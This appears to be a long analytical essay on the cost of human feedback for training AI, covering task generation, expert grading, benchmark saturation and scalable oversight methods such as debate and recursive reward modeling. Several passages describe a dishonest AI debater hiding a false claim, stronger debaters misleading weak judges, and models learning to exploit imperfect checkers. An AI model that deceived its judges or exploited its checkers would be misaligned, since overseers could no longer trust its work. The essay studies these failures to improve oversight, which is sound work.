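In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model generate 500 small websites with 6,842 tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. The rest had dead links or lacked a necessary button. After AI agents and ordinary software checked and repaired the websites, 94.8% of the tasks were possible. People who attempted the tasks succeeded 37% of the time before the repairs and 91% afterward. The process took 18 minutes per website, presumably most or all of it machine time.

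Checkers are harder to fix. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, such as installing a new desktop theme. One AI agent proposed a task and a checker, a second reviewed them, and a third tried the task on a live virtual computer. The process produced more than 24,000 tasks at about $1 per accepted task, and nearly 3,000 of them passed every filter. Even if all 24,000 cost $1 each, those that passed every filter would cost about $8 apiece, at most 1/25 of the price of the cheapest tasks on the market.

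Experts then reviewed 160 attempts and agreed with the automatic checkers on 82.5%. The checkers were less accurate on the failed attempts. The experts judged that 43 attempts had failed, and the checkers passed 11 of them. On everyday computer tasks, the checkers passed nine of 18 failures, though 18 is a very small sample.

Training on these tasks still raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld, a separate test of computer use, from 41.8% to 68.7%. So a checker can make many mistakes and still be useful, at least until the model learns to exploit them.

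A more serious limit is that these experiments mostly train small models. In a sample of Lv and colleagues' tasks, a small model succeeded about 13% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded about half the time. A leading developer has no stronger model to write tasks for its best one. It can plant bugs, or join several solved tasks into a longer one, as Lv and colleagues did, but it can't learn from either method what work a tax accountant does.

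People therefore still tend to come in at the start of the process. *Fara-1.5* (2026) begins by recording people using the kind of software it wants to imitate, and gives the model that proposes tasks a few human-written examples. It also found that varied environments mattered more than the amount of data. If that holds generally, a developer gains more from asking experts about a new kind of work than from having them write another thousand tasks of a familiar kind.

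### How many hours would be left?

Based on market prices, writing 3,000 tasks by hand would take about 4,700 to 46,500 hours. If experts needed half an hour for each of the 160 attempts that Lv and colleagues had them review, the review took 80 hours, at least 98% less than writing the tasks by hand. A more careful developer might have experts spend half an hour on every task, which would take 1,500 hours and still save between two-thirds and 97% of the time.

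A developer that reviewed every task would have to use between three and 31 times as many tasks to bring the hours back to their old level. This is possible. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A quarter of that would pay for training on about two million tasks at $2,400 each. Reviewing each task for half an hour would take a million hours, the same as writing 100,000 rubrics at ten hours each. If experts instead reviewed a random 1% of the tasks, they would need only 10,000 hours.

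## Why judging gets harder as models improve

Half an hour is enough to review a task only if an expert can tell in that time whether the task makes sense and whether the model did it properly. This is harder to assume as models improve. A common argument is that developers will buy fewer human judgments but pay more for each. Easy judgments eventually stop teaching a model anything, so the useful ones concern work that the model still gets wrong. Few people are qualified to spot those mistakes, and it takes them longer, so each judgment costs more.

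Even if all of this is right, it determines only two terms of the spending equation, hours per judgment and hourly pay, so total spending could still rise or fall.

### What one judgment can teach

Information theory measures how much someone can learn from a judgment with two possible outcomes. If the developer can already predict the outcome with probability $p$, the judgment provides on average

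$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. At 50% this is exactly 1 bit. At 90% it is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is

$$0.99 \times 0.0145 + 0.01 \times 6.64 = 0.081$$

A developer would learn about as much from 12 judgments that it can predict 99% of the time as from one that it can predict only half the time.

The first step of the argument is therefore sound, but it doesn't justify paying for expensive experts. In the study of hate speech, a label for a TikTok comment cost 8.3 cents, or about $1 per bit of information if the outcome was 99% predictable. An expert costs $129 an hour at Mercor's rate, and a single either-or judgment provides at most 1 bit, so a judgment that takes an hour costs at least $129 per bit. Developers pay for the expert anyway because information about one subject can't replace information about another, and a model won't learn to draft a contract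 from labeled TikTok comments, however many it gets.

Experts also tend to give more than a verdict. An expert who identifies which of 16 sections of a report contains the error provides 4 bits of information, if each section was equally likely to contain it.

Another weakness of the formula is that it counts noise as information. A coin toss provides a full bit but teaches nothing. If a developer can't predict a judgment because experts would disagree about it, much of the information the formula counts is noise too. The best judgments to buy are on cases where the model is unsure but a good judge would be confident.

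### Who can spot the mistake?

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA (2023), a set of graduate-level science questions, to be hard to answer by searching the web. Experts in a question's field did better than skilled people from other fields who had web access. A developer therefore can't replace a chemist with a skilled non-chemist who can search the web, at least on questions like these.

Omissions are particularly hard for a generalist to catch. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of professional tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter a lot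 if the sale fell through. Every sentence in an answer like this can be true, so a judge has to know about the deadline already to see that anything is wrong. (Surge sells expert labor and benefits if readers conclude that they need tax professionals, but the example is a fair one.)

The best evidence on how long expert judgment takes comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a sales forecast. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task went through about five human reviews, or some 6,600 in total, before any model was tested.

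For a subset of 220 tasks, professionals compared a model's work with that of a human expert in the same occupation, without being told which was which. The comparisons took over an hour on average, whereas contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds to compare two clips of a simulated robot.

The researchers had each model attempt every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or at least 1,980 hours of work. At $129 an hour it would cost about $255,000 to test one model on 220 tasks. (The true figure could be lower if graders ranked several models' work in one sitting.)

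### When experts disagree

Despite all this time and experience, the experts often disagreed. Two experts who graded the same piece of work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, the new experts rated GPT-5's version better 23% of the time.

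Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. This is direct evidence that judging gets harder as models improve, although it compares models from the same period and doesn't follow the same experts over time.

Experts may agree somewhat more on narrower questions, as when Zheng and colleagues asked physicians only whether an answer met a given criterion. But a rubric may just move the disagreement to an earlier stage, when experts decide which criteria to include.

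Disagreement increases the number of judgments that a developer needs. Suppose that one of two pieces of work really is better, and that experts are equally skilled and make mistakes independently. If each expert picks the better piece 82.4% of the time, two experts will agree

$$0.824^2 + 0.176^2 = 71\%$$

of the time, which is about what happened with GDPval. A majority vote of three such experts would be right 92% of the time, and a vote of five 96%.

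Now suppose that models improve until experts agree only 60% of the time. Each expert would then be right in 72% of cases, and it would take nine of them to do as well as three did before. So harder judgments can mean more judgments, too. The developer may need experts' opinions on fewer pieces of work, but it needs several opinions on each. (Voting doesn't help with mistakes that the experts share.)

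### GDPval's graders may have reached their limit

In the original experiment, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71%, according to Kourabi and Patel. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, barely above the 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

The small gain might mean that progress slowed, or that graders often failed to recognize the better work. If a model's work were better every time, experts who recognize the better piece 82% of the time would still prefer the human's in 18% of cases. A score of 84.9%, which includes ties, may therefore be close to the highest these graders could give. That limit would presumably rise if the model's work became obviously better, because the graders would agree more often.

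OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra didn't include a GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026). The company's economists still used the test in December, when *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) linked larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's strongest models.

Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GDPval has no upper limit because, if models overtake people, a strong model's work could replace the human expert's as the standard for comparison. But two strong models are likely to produce work of similar quality, and experts disagree most when the quality is similar.

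### Replacing tests that have become too easy

The GPQA benchmark remained useful for almost three years. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, removed the benchmark's best-known subset, GPQA Diamond, from its main index because models scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

Scores on other tests have risen faster. In 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 35.4% of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on a revised version of the same tier.

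The replacement tests take a lot of expert work. Surge's GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis added in September, has questions about 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for grading the answers. Surge's tax test has 50 simulated cases with 1,789 files. For *AA-Briefcase*, Artificial Analysis's own test, industry experts built projects that would take several weeks and involve thousands of files. The best model scored just 12% on a new test of fields such as chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). That test has only 206 tasks, but making them took 14 specialized data suppliers (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

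At the market prices Barber and Denain collected, 206 tasks would cost about $41,000 to $412,000, or $4.1 million if each cost as much as an unusually complex software task. These are small sums for a leading developer, so tests probably can't support a large market for human feedback unless developers also train on similar tasks.

A low score can also make a model look further from expert level than it is. GPT-6 Astra got 33.2% on GDP.pdf, where an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. If each document has one question with about 13 criteria, and success on one criterion doesn't depend on the others, a model that meets 92% of the criteria will get full credit only about a third of the time. Most of the individual judgments would then be easy to predict and would teach a developer little, even though the overall score is low.

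Some of the new work is needed more to keep tests secret than to make them harder. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so a leaked test needs replacing even if models haven't improved. For the same reason, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests to 40% of its index in September. By late October, tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the index, and it had dropped its version of GDPval.

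### Mercor's hundred experts

The best-known story about demand recovering after models catch up comes from Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2025). *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* describes a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes a leading AI agent made while using a software tool, and wrote rubrics to grade them. At first all 100 could easily make the agent fail, but six months later only 20 could.

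Mercor then gave the agent more tools and asked for tasks that would take a person over ten hours. The agent started failing again, and all 100 people could contribute.

Mercor sells this kind of labor, and Foody gives no failure rates and doesn't name the agent. He may also have picked the most encouraging of many projects. His story is still plausible, and it complicates the usual argument. When the agent improved, the same 100 people became useful again because the work got longer, so Mercor didn't have to find rarer experts. If that is typical, better models will increase hours per judgment much more than hourly pay, which fits the flat or falling pay that many experts report.

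The number of contributors is also a poor measure of demand. A person who used to find a mistake in a few minutes might now need most of a day to design a task, so the project could need far more hours than it did at the start, even though the team is no bigger.

### How long can the tasks get?

About a year after Foody's essay, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed how quickly models had caught up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on a test made up of investment banking, corporate law and consulting tasks that would take a person several hours. That is above the pass rate of around 70% at which developers might drop a task. The average could still include many tasks that the model always fails, but as a group the tasks are nearly too easy to be useful to developers.

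Mercor could respond with tasks that take a week, then a month, then a year. The trouble is that people have to check the results. GDPval tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes to do, and graders spent 109 minutes assessing a model's attempt at one they hadn't graded before, or 27% as long. If that ratio held for longer work, the hours would grow like this:

| Time for a person to do the task | Time to check one attempt | Cost of the check at $129 an hour |
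|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.7 hours | $350 |
| One month (160 hours) | 43 hours | $5,600 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 540 hours | $70,000 |

A developer could afford a few $70,000 judgments, but the wait would be a bigger problem. An expert working 40 hours a week would need more than three months to spend 540 hours checking a year's worth of work, and by then the model that did it might be obsolete. Artificial Analysis found that the leading models changed so quickly in 2026 that it had to update its index before the next full version was ready. Developers would have to split the check among several experts or judge most of the work in pieces.

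Longer tasks can probably renew demand several more times, but not indefinitely. By Foody's account, demand lasts only as long as there are tasks that people can do and agents can't. He also says that people need to teach a model to file taxes only once, after which it can file them forever.

### Above the best human work

What happens when they no longer are? Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organization, asks whether a shortage of training data could stop AI from rapidly improving itself. It separates three things that developers might lack:

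- **Quantity** means more data like the data they already have, such as extra coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** means better examples of a skill that the data already covers, such as an expert's step-by-step solution in place of a student's.
- **Coverage** means data about skills that are missing altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad writing, replacing crowd workers with specialists, and building environments in which a model must recreate software that people made. All of these methods extract skill that people already have or have put into their work. Once a model is better than the best experts, it has no such skill left to learn from, a limit this essay calls the human-quality ceiling. AI then has to create better examples itself, which it could do by spending much longer than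 usual on each problem and training on the results.

Forethought expects this to slow progress without halting it. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer above the ceiling, they will take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each improvement still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought also expects a temporary problem with coverage, because people have written millions of pages about today's AI techniques and none about the ones that AI will invent. Even with both problems, Forethought would be surprised if the process took more than twice as long.

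This assumes that the ceiling makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. If each step above it were harder than the last by a growing factor, progress might not speed up at all. The essay also concedes that many kinds of data are already near the ceiling, so the effect may be small if progress in those areas hasn't slowed.

The essay is about the speed of AI progress, so it doesn't directly support a conclusion about demand for human feedback. If AI can get past the ceiling with data it creates itself, models could keep improving while developers buy fewer and fewer demonstrations from experts.

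Covering every job could still bring one very large burst of demand, after which purchases would largely stop. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, giving AI 300 years' worth of experience of every job in four months. Patwardhan and colleagues started from a list of 831 American occupations. Recording 1,000 people in each for four months, at 160 hours a month, would produce about 530 million hours of demonstrations, over 60 times what Mercor's contractors would supply in a year at their January 2026 rate. Most of these people would be doing their ordinary jobs, so developers would pay mainly for permission to record.

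### Is checking easier than doing?

People might still be able to judge work they couldn't have produced, as they did with the one-legged robot's backflips. Forethought says that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. It also says that human experts already build environments from which models learn to do better than any human example.

GDPval supports this in terms of speed, since grading took about a quarter as long as doing the work. But the graders often disagreed, so the grading wasn't very reliable. Checking would also save less time in Anna's case, because a tax professional would have to think through most of her situation again to be confident that the answer left out nothing important.

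Checking work is most clearly easier than doing it in mathematics and programming, where a proof or a set of tests settles whether the answer is correct. However, a computer can do much of that checking. People's judgments are harder to replace in law, strategy and design, but there the advantage of checking over doing is smaller and less certain. The principle that checking is easier than doing is therefore a good reason to expect AI to keep improving beyond human level, but a much weaker reason to expect that people will be paid to judge the results.

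### When might AI match the best professionals?

Forecasts differ by about 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047.

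Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed position largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

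Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Mechanize's case for expensive tasks, falls in between. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The institute's question requires AI to win in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last one, and demand for experts in most fields could run out years earlier. Its panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra came out. Patel's date, 2030, is the most troubling for data suppliers, because OpenAI, in its later forecast, expects to spend $8 billion on experts and environments that year.

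Some demand for human feedback would remain even if AI matched human experts. Suppose a model and an expert each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and make mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of the questions, and on those the shared answer will be wrong only 1.2% of the time. An expert who is no better than the model can therefore still show which of its answers to trust. But a second model could do the same job for a few cents if its mistakes were as independent of the first model's as the expert's are.

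## How far AI assistance can stretch an hour of human judging

A person who would need 540 hours to check a year's worth of AI work might need far fewer if a second model pointed out where to look. Scalable oversight methods all use this kind of help. Each method's effect on demand for human feedback depends on how many human judgments it needs for a given amount of AI work and how hard those judgments are.

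### Judging books from summaries

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. People first train a model on tasks they can judge unaided. That model then helps them judge a second model's work on harder tasks, the second helps them judge a third, and so on. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a person might rely on models that summarize the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. People do a smaller share of the evaluation at each stage.

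Wu, Ouyang and colleagues used a version of this to train GPT-3 in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Software cut each book into passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized the summaries in groups of about a dozen, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Labelers wrote or compared summaries at each level, but read only the passage or group of summaries the model was working from.

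Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary. Both steps together took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. In the time they needed for 100,000 smaller tasks, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

On average, though, the best model's summaries were rated well below human ones, and just over 5% of them scored 6 out of 7. Labelers also rated the summaries of whole books lower than those at any single level, because mistakes in the small summaries carried over into the larger ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal. A labeler who saw only that summary at the next level up could not have noticed the mistake.

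The researchers couldn't use the shortcut to test the finished model, so they had two labelers read each of 40 new books in full. At 13 hours per reading, that comes to about 1,040 hours.

### Narrowing an argument to one step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of help in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers, a person decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

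*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model has written a large change to a program and another reviews it.

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The programmer traces through the function and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, which uses a library (a ready-made package of code).
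4. The programmer cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code. If reviewing the whole change took eight hours and looking up the number took two minutes (both guesses), a person could judge 240 debates in the time of one full review.

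This relies on the reviewer choosing the right step. If the code is wrong, the programmer's defense must contain a false claim, and a good reviewer steers the debate toward it. Debating even a very long defense needn't take many rounds. If the debaters halve the disputed part each round, they can get from a million steps to one in 20 rounds.

### What the theorems prove about the judge's workload

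Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need a very long time. The three researchers call this only an analogy, because they don't expect any practical learning method to produce perfect debaters.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose one debater, Alice, carries out a long computation made of simple logical operations and writes down the result of each. The other debater, Bob, points to one result and says it is wrong. The judge reads which operation Bob means, Alice's result for it, and its two inputs. If the computation has $s$ operations, this takes at most

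$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits of reading. That is 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion, so a computation a thousand times larger adds only 10 bits. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never makes a mistake. It also counts bits, which is not the same as counting minutes.

Most disputes about AI work depend on human opinion, though, and a table of logical rules can't settle those. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats a person as a source of answers that the debaters can consult or try to predict. If people always give the same answer to the same question, each debate needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. To train a model to write contracts, a developer could then show people a few sentences of each contract instead of the whole document.

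They also allow for questions on which people disagree. In one example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and states that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, people vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. The number of votes needed still doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how much the final conclusion can change when people's answers shift slightly.

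A constant can still be enormous. When $K$ is 1, the published protocol requires

$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

votes to settle one dispute, partly because Alice's estimate has to be right to within a sixth of a percentage point. The usual formula for opinion polls gives about 260,000 votes for that precision, and only about 72 for a margin of 10 points. People who prove theorems like this rarely look for the smallest number that would work, so a practical version would surely use far fewer votes, but the proof might not cover it.

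The theorem also requires the debaters to predict human answers very accurately, and it covers only arguments that people could check in full given enough time.

### Hidden flaws and fragile arguments

A dishonest debater can sometimes hide a false claim where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice says that a very large number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. She and her opponent, Bob, can both use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false. But Bob can't win without showing which one. He would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for a large enough number.

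In the 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob gives a probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then has to pick one where Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If Alice can't find the flaw either, she can't do this reliably, so hiding it no longer helps. A person still judges just one narrow claim at the end. (A revision from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem.)

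The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains which ones and proves a stronger guarantee for a simpler protocol. Suppose a conclusion holds if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the conclusion is false, Alice has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. If Bob then picks one paper at random from Alice's two-thirds, he has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim.

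Suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion. A single false claim would reverse the result, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can win by showing that the argument is too fragile.

Bob's chances get worse when each claim rests on further claims. If there are five levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing the right branch at each, a random path leads to a false claim about once in 1,024 tries, so Bob needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of finding one. A person judges only the claim Bob finally presents, but Bob has to predict how people would judge the other 3,000 or so. If Bob can't, people may have to judge those too, which would take up most of the time the protocol was meant to save. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions about how people judge.

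### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes can do more damage in a debate than in a random check. Suppose an argument has 10,000 correct steps, and people would wrongly reject 1% of them. Someone who checks a step at random will be wrong 1% of the time. A dishonest critic in a debate, however, can search for one of the 100 steps that people would get wrong and challenge it. So a debate may need very few human judgments, but those judgments must be much more reliable than usual.

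Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their 2023 results would still hold if the judge answered some questions incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) covers a simpler case, in which one model tries to convince one person. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. Someone has to measure both rates for each use of the method, which takes more human work.

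### Debates with human judges

The theory gives little indication of how well real people judge debates. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and argued over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. The human judges couldn't read the story. They saw up to 900 words of argument, and software marked which quotations came from the text.

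Judges who had not read the stories chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate. In earlier work, people who could read the stories scored 89%, so the judges who saw a debate did about as well after reading roughly a sixth as much text. But they could have understood the stories if they had read them, so this is better evidence that debate saves reading time than that it helps people judge work beyond their abilities.

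*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions were about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported early research. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again.

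Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debates, whereas a single adviser made no real difference. The starting figure is below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Still, 57.6% is low enough that the judges may have done no better than chance. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged the debates, which would make the margin of error about 10 points.

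The 2024 judges had verified quotations, while the 2026 judges had to rely on the debaters' own claims. Debate probably works best when it ends in something the judge can check, such as a version number.

When individual judges are less accurate, many more of them are needed for a reliable majority vote. If three judges are each right 88% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority will be right 96% of the time. If each judge is right only 57.6% of the time, it would take about 115 of them to reach 95%. Carro and colleagues tried small panels, and their best result was a weighted vote that was right 65.3% of the time.

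They conclude that debate helps people but doesn't reliably help weaker AI judges. The results support this, but the AI judges were far more accurate than the people to begin with. GPT-5.2 picked the right statement 85% of the time before reading a debate and 90% afterward. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop might be due to chance. The comparison is unfair to the people because many of them started with a false belief. Even so, a developer that cared only about accuracy on these questions would have chosen either model over the human judges.

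### When the gap in ability is large

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used AI models in every role to see what happens when the debaters are much stronger than the judge. It rated each model's general ability with Elo scores from a website where users compare answers. Encouragingly for debate, stronger judges picked the truth more often, while stronger debaters were hardly any better at misleading them.

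However, they estimate that at a gap of 400 points, where users would prefer the stronger model's answers 10 to 1, oversight by debate succeeds only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If each judgment were that unreliable, a developer would need a majority vote of about 2,300 independent judges to be right 95% of the time. The estimate comes from trend lines fitted to older models and a simple form of debate, so newer methods might do better. One alternative, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), has the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

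Weak-to-strong generalization, which Collin Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, leaves the judge as it is. A strong model trains on the weaker judge's labels, in the hope that it will learn what the judge meant instead of copying the judge's mistakes.

If the supervisor's mistakes are random, a strong model that has already learned the subject might learn to follow one simple rule that explains most of the labels. The developer would then need only ordinary judges, and AI progress wouldn't make their judgments more expensive. The model could still learn systematic mistakes, just as a reward model does. The developer would need some labels from a better judge to find out whether it had.

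### Dividing the work between people and AI

In the studies so far, people had AI help on every case. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) combined that help with the routing that some developers already use to save labor. The Google DeepMind researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated every sentence 50 times. The researchers measured its confidence as the share of ratings that agreed with the majority.

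When confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 sentences, the researchers used the majority vote of people from Prolific instead.

| Who rated | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI only | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were worse than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they were better on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

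In the same study, people made 25.2 ratings an hour when they rated everything without help and 14.8 when they rated uncertain sentences with the AI's evidence. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, a rough estimate is that the full set would take 419 hours and the 280 uncertain sentences 104. Human hours would fall by about 75%, even though each rating took 70% longer. Those 104 hours of work left about 69 fewer errors than the AI alone, or one fewer for every hour and a half.

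### When help leads people astray

Only one of the nine versions of the assistant improved average accuracy on the 280 sentences by a statistically significant amount compared with no assistance. That version showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict.

| The AI's own verdict was | People without help | People with evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
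| wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The researchers call this over-reliance, and warning people that the AI could be mistaken didn't prevent it.

Over-reliance on AI defeats the purpose of paying for human feedback, because the developer pays for judgments it already has. If people had copied the AI's verdict on all 280 sentences, their accuracy would have been 60.5%, about 11 points lower than the majority of unassisted raters achieved.

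One version imitated a short debate by showing an argument that the sentence was accurate next to one that it wasn't. People didn't over-rely on it, but it didn't help them, and Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored it.

These results changed in a later round, after raters from the same pool had become more practiced. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% (for individual ratings, not majority votes). Sending uncertain sentences to people still helped, but showing the raters evidence no longer did, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them significantly less accurate. A developer that tested an assistant once and kept using it might therefore pay for an assistant that makes its raters less accurate.

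### Fewer hours, or more judging?

Assistance that lets people judge faster makes each judgment cheaper, so developers may buy more of them. Suppose help cuts both the time and the price of a judgment by 90%, and the price elasticity of demand for judgments is a constant $\varepsilon$. Developers then buy $10^{\varepsilon}$ times as many judgments, and total human hours change by a factor of

$$\frac{10^{\varepsilon}}{10} = 10^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

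With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about three times as many judgments, and hours of human judging fall by 68%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 32 times as many, and hours more than triple.

For work that nobody checks today, the hours of human judging can only rise. A developer might never pay $70,000 to have a year's worth of AI work checked. If debate cut the checking from 540 hours to five, it would cost about $645. A developer that bought a thousand such judgments a year would add 5,000 hours of human judging.

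Debate makes the remaining human judgments easier as well as rarer, and AI can take over easy judgments most easily. For example, a short script could look up the library's version number. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to score a stronger model's answers during training when the judge is weaker. If an AI model is a good enough judge, cheaper judging creates no work for humans. People would still judge the disputes that end in a question of human opinion, such as whether a study's methods are clearly flawed.

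Neither effect seems to have changed the market much so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reviewed the field in 2026 and found no documented case of a leading developer using these oversight protocols in production. Developers keep much of their training private, so undocumented use is possible.

### The people that the research needs

Research on assistance also takes human time. Jain and colleagues' experiments involved about 6,200 hours of rating. Their best method saves about 315 hours on 1,918 sentences compared with having people rate everything, so it would have to be used on about 38,000 sentences to save as much time as the experiments took. Khan and colleagues used more than 1,000 hours. Adding the 1,040 hours of reading for the book summaries brings the total to about 8,200 hours, or 5% of what Mercor's contractors seemed to work in a single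 week in January 2026. Research like this would have to grow many times over to add much to total hours.

This research does need unusual participants. People who already know the answer can't help test whether debate works, so Khan and colleagues showed each story only once, and Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate. The DeepMind study found that practice also changes how people respond to help. If a contractor in the unaided group secretly asks a chatbot, the researchers can no longer compare aided judging with unaided judging.

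A harder problem is getting gold labels, the known right answers that researchers need to test whether a method helps people judge work that is too difficult for them. So far, researchers have made the judge artificially weak on questions whose answers are known. Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge, Carro and colleagues recruited people who weren't experts, and studies of weak-to-strong generalization use a less capable model in place of the person. Each approach requires someone who can answer the question without help, and there may be no such person for work beyond the best experts.

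Jain and colleagues rated single sentences instead of whole answers because good gold labels were easier to collect. To test the same method on a long research report, they would need someone who knew every mistake in it. They could plant mistakes, but those might be much easier to find than the ones a strong model makes by itself.

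## Judgments about what people want, and standards that keep changing

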